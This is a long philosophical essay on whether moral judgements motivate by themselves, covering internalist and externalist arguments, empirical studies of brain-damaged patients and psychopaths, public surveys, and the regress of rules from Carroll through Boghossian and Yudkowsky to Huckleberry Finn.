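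Svavarsdóttir accepts something close to the picture Smith rejects. She thinks good people have a "desire to be moral", which includes a concern for what is fair, honest and kind. This desire helps take them from judging that they ought to help someone to wanting to help, though they need not be thinking of it at the time. The desire to help can later become independent of the desire to be moral. For example, a child may at first be polite to strangers because it is right, and later because she cares about their feelings.

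Lillehammer points out that the man who saves his wife has not changed his mind about anything, so the example tells us little about people who have. He also gives cases in which a de dicto desire to do what is right seems admirable. A woman who is temporarily tired of her husband meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, but at the moment she doesn't care about them. Her general desire to do what is right stops her. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and judges that he must go to the police, although he knows his son will be executed. Surely we do not think a good father would have an underived desire to send his son to his death.

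Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, adds a comparison with health. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. She does not seem to be a health fetishist. If anything, that label would better fit someone who cares about spirulina for its own sake. What makes food healthy also varies with circumstances, since leafy vegetables rich in vitamin K may be bad for someone taking the blood thinner warfarin. In Bosco's other example, Sean becomes convinced that he ought to vote for the social democrats, although the libertarians would serve his financial interests better. He votes for the social democrats because he wants to do what is right, and it would be odd to call that a vice.

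The example of Haley shows less than the others, because the people we love matter to us in a way that spirulina does not. A man who consulted experts about whether to care for his wife would still be missing something. But together the replies show that wanting to do what is right is not in itself a fault. Smith's charge is persuasive against someone who cares only about doing what is right, but externalists need not say that good people are like that.

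Externalists can also question how much of the link between moral judgement and motivation needs explaining. Faraci and McPherson suggest that good people have many overlapping motives, such as kindness, prudence, respect and a wish to be able to justify what they do. A friend who persuades you to change your vote will usually appeal to some of these. This would also explain why motivation sometimes fails to follow. Many people say they ought to be vegan but cannot get themselves to care, and vegan philosophers often believe them, because distant animal suffering engages few of our ordinary feelings. Lillehammer adds that Smith's generalisation concerns only the good and strong-willed. Perhaps we call people good and strong-willed only if their moral judgements reliably move them, in which case the connection follows from what we mean by "good" and not from the nature of moral judgement.

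### Reliable or fitting

Suikkanen offers a different argument against explanations that require an additional desire or a special disposition like Copp's. He assumes that our ancestors survived better because judgements about what they ought to do shaped their motives, which helped them to plan and to hunt together. He then asks what mechanism natural selection was likely to produce. Some marine bacteria have to avoid oxygen. They could detect either oxygen or depth, but a depth detector would mislead them wherever deep water contained oxygen. Similarly, a judgement that needs a further desire to motivate us will fail to do so whenever that desire is too weak. Suikkanen concludes that we probably evolved to make judgements that produce motivation directly, given only a general tendency towards coherence.

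Suikkanen's argument depends on how strong the further desire is likely to be. Evolution has made hunger strong enough that we can rely on it to make us eat, and it could have made a desire to do what we ought strong enough too. The general tendency towards coherence may also fail. His conclusion also concerns what usually happens in human beings, so it would not show that Patrick is impossible.

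Wallace thinks that even a perfectly reliable desire to be moral would leave something out. If externalism is all there is to say, he argues, then caring about doing what is right is an optional extra, like a taste for clams. Besides being drawn to right actions, virtuous people think that the rightness of an action counts in favour of doing it, and that their motivation is a fitting response. Without some account of why it is fitting, morality could be a collective fetish, an intense interest in something that does not deserve it. This seems a better objection than Smith's, but it changes the question from whether moral judgements motivate to whether they ought to. As Wallace acknowledges, answering it requires a substantive argument that moral considerations are reasons, and such an argument cannot be neutral between internalists and externalists.

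In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that there are facts about what we have reason to do only if all fully rational beings would converge on the same basic desires, and he tried to show that they would. He now considers that defence of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments carefully and still disagree, one ending up with utilitarian desires and the other with contractualist ones. To say which of them started from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, which he had hoped to determine by appealing to convergence. He still believes that morality gives everyone reasons, but he now tries to derive them from the nature of agency. His internalism does not depend on whether he succeeds. If Mele's depressed woman believes that every rational being would want her to help her uncle, and she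 has no desire to help him, her attitudes conflict even if her belief is false.

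## What psychopathy, brain damage and surveys show

Mele's depressed woman and Svavarsdóttir's Patrick are invented, so internalists and their opponents can each imagine them in whatever way suits their theory. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies argued that people with a certain brain injury are real counterexamples to internalism. Other researchers have studied psychopaths, who seem to know that their crimes are wrong but not to care. A few have asked members of the public whether such indifference is possible.

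### Patients with ventromedial damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People who injure it as adults often keep their intelligence but begin to behave recklessly or callously, a condition neurologists call "acquired sociopathy". The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through his skull in 1848.

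Roskies's argument relies on two kinds of test. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio published a study of one such patient, whose social and moral knowledge seemed intact. Patients with this damage typically do well on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012). Kohlberg's best-known question is whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Examiners score the reasons people give rather than the verdict.

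The other test measures skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Most people sweat slightly more when they see an upsetting picture, such as one of a mutilated body. Damasio and two colleagues reported in 1990 that a few patients with ventromedial damage did not, although they still responded normally to simpler stimuli such as a loud noise.

Roskies concludes that these patients make ordinary moral judgements but are not moved by them. She thinks this refutes simple internalism, and that Smith's version avoids refutation only because it is trivial. If she is right, an agent can represent a norm, and even accept it, without being moved by it. This is consistent with the representation requirement.

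The evidence that the patients lack motivation is weak, however. Yang, a philosopher at Xiamen University, objects that skin conductance probably doesn't measure motivation. A surgeon may look calmly at an open wound and still want to close it. In their 2008 criticism of Roskies's argument, Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine pointed out that the patients in the 1990 experiment did not respond when they only looked at the pictures, but did respond when they had to describe them. The patients' bad conduct doesn't show that they lack moral motivation either, because someone with a faint moral inclination would behave just as badly if their impulses always overrode it.

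Michael Cholbi (2006) accepted that the patients reason well, understand moral concepts and lack motivation, but doubted that they have moral beliefs. You can see that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that enslaving people is wrong. Perhaps the patients are merely good at this kind of conditional reasoning. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that the patients could not work out from conditionals alone whether it is wrong to sell human beings, yet they answer such questions as other people do. Cholbi could say that they merely suppose that slavery is wrong, but he would then have to explain how a brain injury turned their old beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

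Cholbi also argues that beliefs show in conduct as well as speech. If a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, we doubt that he believes it. Roskies answers that this argument begs the question if it assumes that anyone who believes an act is right must be motivated to do it. If it assumes only that such people are usually motivated, the patients may be exceptions. This is a good reply to Cholbi, but it does not show that the patients are exceptions.

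His third argument was that the patients misread other people's minds and may therefore misread their own. Roskies points out that the test they failed involved faux pas, which required them to work out how a tactless remark makes someone feel. They passed the standard tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs. She adds that Fermat presumably knew he believed his last theorem, although he could not have justifiably attributed that belief to anyone else.

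In place of internalism, Roskies proposes that the ventromedial region connects moral thinking with emotion and motivation, and that people need this connection to learn moral concepts but not to keep them. She compares damage to this region with damage to the hippocampus, after which people cannot form new memories of facts and events but still remember what happened before the injury. Her proposal would explain why people who suffer ventromedial damage in early childhood do not seem to learn moral concepts at all.

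An internalist could welcome part of this. If nobody can acquire moral concepts without the connection, the patients were presumably once moved by their moral judgements, as the retired aid worker was. They would then be counterexamples to simple internalism but not to the deferred version, which counts past motivation.

Kennett and Fine have a more damaging objection. Simple internalism is about what happens when a person judges that she herself ought to do something, whereas Kohlberg's question is about what a fictional husband should do. Damasio described a patient who listed many sensible ways to handle a social situation, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. If the patients never reach a verdict about what they themselves ought to do now, their lack of motivation is no counterexample. Roskies's example about selling human beings does not answer this objection, because it concerns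 a general rule. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) offers internalists another explanation, that the patients do judge what they ought to do, but more weakly, and so are less motivated.

### Psychopaths

About 1% of people are psychopaths, according to *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*. Examiners usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist, scoring 20 characteristics on a three-point scale. One of the characteristics is lack of remorse, so the checklist partly selects for indifference to morality. But a counterexample to simple internalism requires someone with no moral motivation at all, and a high score does not show this because the checklist measures indifference by degrees.

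In 1995, James Blair tested whether psychopaths understand the difference between moral rules and conventions. Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three can tell the two apart. They say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair put similar questions to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths tended to treat every rule as the other patients treated moral rules, and said that almost nothing would become acceptable with permission. One might have expected them to make the opposite mistake and treat the rule against hitting as just another school rule.

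Blair suspected that the psychopaths were trying to look reformed in the hope of being released. He still thought they could not make the distinction, since people who could would presumably have given more convincing answers. Internalists have used his result to argue that psychopaths do not fully grasp moral concepts. But Blair tested only ten psychopaths, and they may have condemned everything because it seemed the safest way to impress their doctors.

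Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive in 2012. They gave 109 prisoners a list of wrongful acts and told them that half were wrong even without a rule against them. The prisoners had to say which, so they gained nothing by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, although intelligence did. Prisoners with more of the emotional features of psychopathy, such as callousness, did somewhat worse. The study is better evidence than Blair's because it is larger and its test is harder to fake. Its format is a weakness, though, because a prisoner who knows how many acts belong in each group can do well by working out how other people would sort them. An internalist will say that this is moral judgement only in R. M. Hare's "inverted commas" sense (he is not the Hare who wrote the checklist).

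In their 2010 paper *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Maaike Cima and colleagues gave psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people dilemmas such as whether to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five others. The three groups gave similar patterns of answers, which supports the claim that psychopaths know right from wrong. The dilemmas did not measure whether anyone cared, so the claim that psychopaths don't care is based on what they are like in general.

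Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, came closer to measuring both. They asked 102 French students whether sacrificing someone was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits were related to their answers about what they would do, but not to their answers about what was acceptable. An externalist would expect this pattern. However, the participants were students, not diagnosed psychopaths, and they only reported what they would do in a footbridge dilemma.

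Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral answers was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas like the footbridge, and 0.10 for Kohlberg's kind of reasoning, which was not statistically significant. The unpublished samples averaged 0.03, so the overall figure may be too high.

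This counts heavily against the popular idea that psychopaths have no grasp of right and wrong. But only about 400 participants came from prisons or other forensic and psychiatric settings. Most of the others were students or members of the public, who typically filled in questionnaires about their own personalities. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, but with so few offenders they could easily have missed one. They also scored willingness to kill one person to save several as atypical, whereas a utilitarian would call it correct, so the scoring depends on assumptions about morality.

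Someone who would push the man off the bridge may care a great deal about the five people or very little about the rule against killing. Researchers who use the "CNI model" separate these possibilities by varying whether a rule forbids or demands the action in each dilemma, and whether the action does more good than harm or more harm than good. They use the answers to estimate how sensitive people are to consequences and to norms, and how much people prefer not to act. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this work, reports that people with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to moral norms, while the results on consequences vary between studies.

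Such findings help internalists, because they suggest that people who care less about norms also rely on them less when they judge. Externalists can answer that people who do not care about morality pay less attention to it, and therefore judge differently. The deficit may also be limited to some kinds of wrong. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three studies in which psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about physically hurting them.

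Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, thinks researchers have been wrong to look for an inability to make moral judgements in psychopaths. They expected to find one because they assumed that psychopaths have no emotions. If psychopaths instead have weaker emotions, we should expect smaller differences in their judgements. An internalist could add that weaker judgements bring weaker motivation. But even in ordinary people, the strength of motivation does not seem to follow the strength of moral opinions very closely. Two friends may be equally convinced that factory farming is wrong, although only one gives up her weekends to campaign against it.

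### Asking ordinary people

If internalism is true because of what "moral judgement" means, ordinary speakers should hesitate to say that someone judges an act wrong but is completely indifferent to it. Shaun Nichols tested this in 2002. He described to 26 people a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence, John, who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of them said that John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong.

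The question was about understanding, and you can understand a norm without accepting it, as the tourist with the hat does. An internalist can therefore agree that John understands our moral rules but deny that he judges by them. This makes the result weaker evidence than it first appears that the ordinary concept of moral judgement is externalist.

The wording of the question does seem to affect people's answers. In 2015, Gunnar Björnsson, Caj Strandberg and colleagues published a repeat of Nichols's study, which gave quite different results, along with surveys that changed the question. People were more willing to say that an unmoved person understood that an act was wrong than that he believed it. Björnsson and his colleagues concluded that a majority of people have some internalist conception of moral belief, and that an overwhelming majority might. Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism,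 amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, discusses a similar difference, in which people's answers lean towards externalism when the question is whether the amoralist knows that something is wrong, and towards internalism when it is whether he believes it.

This is puzzling, because philosophers usually assume that whoever knows something also believes it. Perhaps people take "John knows that stealing is wrong" to mean that he has been told so, and "John believes that stealing is wrong" to mean that it is one of his convictions. If so, the surveys have found two ordinary notions, and only the second requires motivation.

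Yet people asked for their own opinion do not always give internalist answers. In a 2013 study, Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund asked people whether someone with no motivation to help could still think that she was morally required to. The answers gave little support to the best-known forms of internalism. Björklund and colleagues mention the possibility that philosophers who disagree about amoralists have different concepts of moral judgement. The same could be true of the public, in which case a majority either way would show which concept is more common rather than which side is right.

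### What counts as a moral judgement

Suppose a man does well on Kohlberg's test, tells the examiner that robbery is wrong and then robs a shop without remorse. An externalist will take his answers as evidence of what he judges and the robbery as evidence that he does not care. An internalist will take the robbery and the lack of remorse as evidence about what he judges too, since they suggest that his answers did not express a real moral judgement. Antti Kauppinen raised this worry about all such research in 2008. If we use a theory of moral judgement to interpret the data, we cannot also treat them as independent support for that theory.

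In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man who uses colour words without knowing what he is missing. A colour-blind driver may know that a light is red because it is the top one, and stop, without seeing it as red. Moral reasoning tests cannot settle whether judging an act wrong is more like knowing a fact or seeing a colour, so they cannot show whether the psychopath's moral opinions are like this driver's knowledge.

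The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* argues that psychopaths can state moral rules but do not "appreciate" them, and so speak in inverted commas. If appreciating a rule includes being moved by it, internalism is true by definition and testing psychopaths is unnecessary. Kennett and Fine use a fairer criterion. They think that psychopaths' moral statements are too erratic and inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. Internalists and externalists could both accept consistency as a test, since it does not depend on motivation. However, the evidence for a general inconsistency now looks weaker than it did when Blair's study was the main source.

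Another approach is to treat moral judgement as a natural kind, as chemists treat gold. Researchers would first find out what typical moral judgements have in common, and then check how much of it psychopaths share. But psychopaths may have only part of the capacity for moral judgement. They would then not be clear examples of either people who judge without being moved or people who do not judge at all.

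### What would shift the debate

A more persuasive experiment would settle on criteria for moral judgement that both sides accept before measuring motivation. Participants might have to apply a norm to unfamiliar cases, defend their verdicts and draw consistent conclusions from them. They should also give their own opinion separately from society's, as some researchers using the CNI model have begun to ask. A better measure of motivation than sweat could be whether people will give up some money or effort to do what they have just said they ought to do, and whether their choices change when they change their minds.

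Suppose some patients with ventromedial damage met all these criteria, judged that they themselves ought to help someone, and then made no more effort to help than if they had judged the opposite. Suppose they still worked hard for other things they wanted. It would be very difficult to claim that their judgements motivated them weakly or were not real judgements. A single clear case of this kind would refute simple internalism.

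The opposite result could not prove internalism in the same way. Suppose that in every group of patients, whatever weakened moral motivation also made moral judgement less consistent, and by about as much. That would be good evidence that the two depend on the same mechanism in humans, but a different kind of mind might still have one without the other.

Even patients who are unmoved by their moral judgements would not refute Smith's version of internalism, since he could call them practically irrational. Testing his version would require people who are unmoved by their moral judgements but whose attitudes are otherwise coherent. Patients whose brain injuries disrupt their decisions about nearly everything are unlikely to meet the second condition.

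## Why some norms must work without being represented

Under the representation requirement, a norm can move an agent only if the agent has a state with that norm as its content. One argument against this requirement needs no experiments. If an agent had to represent every norm it acted on, it would also have to represent the norms for using its representations, then the norms for using those, and so on without end, so it could never act. The research on psychopaths and brain-damaged patients addresses a different question, whether someone can accept a norm and not be moved by it.

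### Achilles and the Tortoise

The best-known version of the argument is a short dialogue from 1895, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The two characters discuss a piece of reasoning from Euclid:

(A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
(B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
(Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but asks Achilles to treat him as someone who doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes this conditional in his notebook as C and asks the Tortoise to accept it, which he does. The Tortoise then points out that "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true" is a further claim, so Achilles has to write that down as D. Months later Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

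Because A and B already entail Z, adding C does not strengthen the proof. The Tortoise needs to move from believing A and B to believing Z, and C is only another thing to believe. Logicians therefore distinguish premises from rules of inference, such as modus ponens, which lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". We can write modus ponens down as a sentence, but drawing a conclusion from it still takes reasoning.

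Boghossian (2012) points out in *Blind Rule-Following* that a regress like the one for modus ponens also threatens bad reasoning. A gambler who bets on black after a long run of reds is following a bad rule, and he still has to get from the rule and the run of reds to his bet. So the puzzle is not only about what justifies us in using modus ponens, though readers often take it that way.

### Rules and their application

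Kant saw the difficulty more than a century before Carroll. In a passage that Hlobil quotes in *Intrinsic Responsibility for Rule-Following*, Kant considered whether logic could teach us to decide which cases fall under a rule. It could only do this by giving us another rule, and we would then have to judge which cases fall under that one. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that improves with practice but not with instruction.

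Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil whose teacher tells him to keep adding 2. He does well up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil may apply that explanation, and any further one, just as strangely. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that we show this grasp in what we do. Crispin Wright (2012) thinks this regress concerns what a rule I already grasp requires of me now, whereas Saul Kripke, in his influential reading, connects it with the question of which rule I have been following all along.

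Boghossian's version assumes that the rule's meaning is clear. Suppose you have resolved to answer every email as soon as you receive it, and one arrives. To act on your resolution, you have to think, however fleetingly, that you have just received this email, and conclude that you should answer it. That is an inference, and to infer is to follow a rule. If following that rule also means representing it and inferring what it requires, you need a second inference, which needs a third, and so on without end, so you never reply.

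He sets out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. It is possible to follow a rule.
2. Following a rule means acting on one's acceptance of it.
3. Accepting a rule means being in a state that represents its general content.
4. Acting on such a state involves inferring what the rule requires in the circumstances.
5. Inferring involves following a rule.

Boghossian finds the third claim the easiest to give up. He argues that at the most basic level we must follow rules without representing what they require, or "blindly", as Wittgenstein put it. The obvious alternative, that accepting a rule is being disposed to behave as it requires, faces three objections. First, people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions don't settle which rule they are following. Second, nobody is disposed to apply modus ponens to sentences too long to read in a lifetime, although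 the rule covers them. Third, accepting a rule should explain why someone is disposed to follow it, which it could not do if the two were the same thing. Boghossian is left with what he calls an antinomy, because we have to make sense of rule-following and apparently cannot. The only way out he can see is to deny the fourth claim and say that a general rule can be someone's reason without any inference, though he isn't sure that this is intelligible.

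These are serious problems for a theory of what it is to follow one rule rather than another. They do not support the representation requirement, because the regress is just as bad whether or not dispositions can replace representations. Some also matter less if we ask only what produces behaviour. Boghossian himself says that a calculator's programming for addition explains its answers, although it does not add for a reason.

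Robert Brandom reads Kant as holding that we act on our acknowledgement of rules, but he thinks this acknowledgement cannot always take the form of an explicit rule. He takes the regress of rules to show that explicit rules depend on norms implicit in practice. A community can treat behaviour as correct or incorrect by rewarding or punishing it, even if no one has formulated a rule. At an auction, for example, someone who raises an arm has made a bid and owes the money, whether or not they know it.

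Hlobil objects that a person who bids by accident is bound by the rules of bidding but isn't following them. This seems right, since the rules had no influence on why the person raised an arm. A regular bidder is a better case for Brandom, because other people's reactions have trained her to raise her arm only when she is ready to pay. Hlobil replies by imagining a society in which people are disposed to beat each other with sticks in certain situations, but for all they know the beatings are random. They would be training one another by accident, and he doubts that the beatings would count as sanctions. For Hlobil, then, sanctions are possible only among people who already follow rules, so they cannot explain how rule-following is possible.

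### Taking the means to one's ends

A similar regress arises for action. Suppose a woman at a party wants to catch the last train home and knows that she has to leave now. She isn't enjoying the party, and nothing else is keeping her there. She also accepts that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends. When a friend points out that she therefore ought to leave, she agrees but stays on the sofa.

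A desire to take the means to her ends would not help her, because it would only give her a second end. Leaving the party would then be a means both to catching the train and to satisfying the new desire, but her problem is that she does not take the means to her ends. James Dreier used this kind of argument to claim that the rule about means and ends has a special status, because no further desire could get us to follow it.

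Peter Railton also connected this rule with Carroll's paradox. In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (Railton 1997), he looks for requirements that do not depend on what a person happens to want. He begins with belief, where such requirements seem familiar, since two people with the same evidence and background beliefs are usually supposed to have the same reasons to believe something, whatever their goals. He then argues for a similar basis for action.

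Brunero (2005) rejects both Dreier's and Railton's accounts of what follows from Carroll's regress about means and ends. He holds that being rational about means and ends involves a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the means. This commitment cannot also be one of the things it combines. In the train example, the commitment would connect the woman's wish to get home with her getting up. If we added it to her wishes, something would still have to connect those wishes with her getting up.

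Brunero adds that this does not support instrumentalism, the view that practical rationality consists only in taking the means to one's ends. He seems to be right. The regress shows that the woman's attitudes need some connection to what she does, but that connection need not always involve taking a means to an end. Someone might pick up a child because it is crying, without first adopting the child's comfort as an end and working out how to achieve it.

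### Yudkowsky's fuzzle

The clearest practical version of the argument comes from a blog post by the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Created Already In Motion* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes a mind with a store of beliefs, or "belief pool", that includes these two:

(A) If a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is fuzzle.
(B) There is a toddler on the train tracks.

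The mind can use modus ponens, so it concludes that pulling the toddler off the tracks is fuzzle. If it can only draw conclusions, it leaves the toddler there. To act, it also needs what Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic", a process that sends an act to the system controlling its movements whenever the belief pool contains the belief that the act is fuzzle.

No further belief can replace this process. The mind might come to believe that it is fuzzle to send fuzzle acts to the motor system, but this belief would have no more effect than its other beliefs. A proof that minds with the process are more fuzzle than minds without it would help only if the mind already had another process, one that rewrites the mind's code in whatever way the mind believes to be more fuzzle. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind must be "created already in motion" and that no argument could persuade a rock.

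A commenter called Ari objected that this begs the question. Ari thought that even if the belief pool contains "X is fuzzle" and the mind has the dynamic, a second dynamic is needed to run the first, then a third to run the second. The reply was that "dynamics don't say things; they do things." This is a good answer because Ari treats the process as if it were a description of a process. A written description does nothing until someone or something carries it out, but a mousetrap does not need a second spring to make the first one close. We can still ask why the process occurs, and the answer will be about nerves or circuits.

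Another commenter complained that "fuzzle", as described, just means whatever the mind chooses to do, and has nothing to do with morality in particular. This complaint shows how little the example assumes about moral judgement. An internalist can say that the label "fuzzle" means "right" only in a mind where it tends to lead to action, so a mind without the process has not judged that saving the child is right. An externalist can say that the label gets its meaning from how the mind reasons with it, which would make a mind without the process an amoralist like Svavarsdóttir's Patrick.

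The example does not favour either side of the dispute about the Humean theory. A Humean can call the process a desire to do what is fuzzle, since many Humeans think of desires as dispositions to act. An anti-Humean can say that the process is how a belief moves an agent without a desire. But neither can explain the rescue by adding another item to the belief pool, even if the item is "I want to do what is fuzzle".

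### Attempts to stop the regress

Boghossian has also defended a principle that seems to keep the regress going. According to his "taking condition", to infer you must take your premises to support your conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of this. This is close to a representation requirement for reasoning. It is motivated by cases like one in Pavese's *Reasoning and Presuppositions* (2021), in which a depressed person's happy thoughts always bring on gloomy ones. One thought causes another, but the person isn't reasoning, and it makes little sense to ask whether they have good grounds for the gloomy thought. The taking condition explains why, since the person doesn't take the happy thought to support the gloomy one.

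Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, asks what the content of this "taking" could be. Suppose I know that it rained last night, and that if it rained, the streets are wet. My taking might be general, such as that any step of this form is all right. I would then have to recognise that the step to "the streets are wet" has this form, which is another inference. Or my taking might be specific to these premises and this conclusion. But people can make indefinitely many new inferences, so they cannot already have a specific taking for each. They would have to derive each one from something more general, which also requires inference.

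Wright points out that unconscious systems are no better than people at completing an infinite series of tasks, so it doesn't help to say that all this happens below the level of consciousness. He allows one possible escape, in which a state controls what a system does, in line with the state's content, without the system processing that content. But such control would itself be a transition that no taking licenses. Once we accept such transitions, Wright sees no good reason to deny that inference could be one of them, so he gives up the taking condition.

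Pavese thinks this is hasty, because without the condition we need another explanation of how reasoning differs from the depressed person's associations. She keeps the condition and instead rejects the assumption that the taking functions as an extra premise. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red and concludes that a substance is an acid takes it for granted that the test works. On Pavese's view, what a reasoner takes for granted can be part of the structure of the reasoning rather than one of its inputs. The chemist could make it a premise, but she would then have to take something else for granted. Pavese concludes that reasoning without presuppositions is impossible.

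This may well describe the chemist better than Wright does, and it allows that every inference involves a representation. But it stops the regress only because the chemist can use her presupposition without reasoning from it. The presupposition affects her conclusion in the way Wright allowed for, without a further representation to license the effect. *The Hereby-Commit Account of Inference* stops the regress differently. It holds that drawing an inference constitutes representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. If so, every inference includes this representation, but the representation is not an earlier state that produces the inference.

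Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, has a more ingenious reply to the Tortoise. The regress depends on each new premise being about the earlier premises only. Suppose Achilles offers a premise that also mentions itself:

(C′) From A, B and C′, Z follows.

If the Tortoise accepts C′, he has already accepted that Z follows from A, B and C′, so he cannot go on to question it. But a similar conditional that mentions itself, "if A, B and this sentence are true, the moon is made of green cheese", leads to Curry's paradox, in which one can use a sentence of this type to prove anything. Simchen avoids this danger by using two premises that mention each other instead of one that mentions itself.

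This prevents the Tortoise from consistently accepting all the premises while doubting that Z follows from them, but it does not make him believe Z. Simchen acknowledges that the Tortoise may still fail or refuse to draw the conclusion, and he thinks this is a question about the Tortoise's psychology, not a reason for scepticism about rules. That is reasonable if the puzzle is about justification, but if we want to know what moves an agent, we are asking about psychology.

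Gilbert Ryle wrote that rules, "like birds, must live before they can be stuffed", meaning that people must be able to reason before they can formulate rules of reasoning. Simchen thinks even this concedes too much. For him, a rule represents a pattern in behaviour and is not part of that behaviour, just as a drawing of a machine is not part of the machine. The usual rule for addition doesn't even specify whether to add the tens or the units first, and on this view it is a mistake to look for the rule inside the person who adds. Simchen therefore agrees that people can reason without consulting a rule, but he would also deny that an unrepresented rule plays any part in their reasoning.

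### What the regress proves

If an agent can take only finitely many steps, and a norm it represents leads it to act, then at least one step from the representation to the act must occur without the agent using a representation of a norm for that step. Otherwise, each step would require an earlier step in which the agent used such a representation, and the agent would have to take infinitely many. One could avoid this conclusion by supposing that a step guides itself, an option Hlobil includes in his classification of possible views, but it is hard to see how a step could depend on itself having already happened.

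Even if some norms must work without being represented, there may be no norm that an agent could never represent. For example, a computer may have a circuit that multiplies directly. Engineers could replace the circuit with a stored program that explicitly represents the procedure, but other circuits would have to run the program. For each step in a process, there might be an agent that could represent and consult it, but no agent can do this for all the steps at once.

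Whether the regress refutes the representation requirement depends on how we describe the step taken without a representation. Kant's answer suggests a way to keep the requirement. If applying a rule is not a case of following one, then the norm about lost property, which Ruth represents, guides her, but no norm guides her step from that judgement to the owner's door. Hlobil finds this position unstable. Someone who accepts that assertions should be true, but rejects every standard for applying this norm to their own assertion that it is raining, has in effect rejected the norm for that assertion. This is a good reason to think we can apply norms correctly or incorrectly by our own lights. But a standard can apply to a step without guiding it, as Hlobil's own objection about the auction shows.

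The best case against the requirement comes from learning. Suppose adults correct a child's bad inferences until she usually makes good ones. The standard of good reasoning then helps explain how she reasons now, and the regress shows that she cannot be consulting a representation of it at every step. Anyone who still says she merely conforms to the standard at the last step has to say the same of every reasoner, including the most careful logician. This position is consistent, but it means all guidance by norms ends in a step that no norm guides. It seems more natural to say that the standard guides her by way of the habits she has learned.

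None of this shows that a moral norm can work without being represented. The step that needs no representation may be general, as in Yudkowsky's example, where one process carries out whatever acts the mind believes to be fuzzle. That mind could hold all its moral norms as beliefs, and it would stop rescuing toddlers from train tracks if we deleted its belief that rescuing them is fuzzle. In another possible mind, the sight of a child in danger leads directly to a rescue, whatever the mind believes about what is right. Both minds avoid the regress. To find out whether people are ever like the second, we have to look at particular cases, such as Huckleberry Finn helping a runaway slave while believing that it is wrong.

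## Acting for a reason without representing it as a reason

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him, because everyone he knows thinks that helping a slave escape is stealing, and Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never done Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". As he sets off for the shore in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. He keeps them away from the raft by letting them think his father is on board with smallpox. Afterwards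 he feels low, because he believes he has done wrong.

### What moved Huck

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By "sympathy" Bennett means fellow-feeling, such as pity, as distinct from any judgement about what one ought to do. He points out that the reasons Huck considers, which concern property and ingratitude, are all on the side of his conscience, whereas Jim's words of friendship only make him feel sick. On this reading, Huck's feelings stop him from doing what he thinks right, and he sees no reason for what he does.

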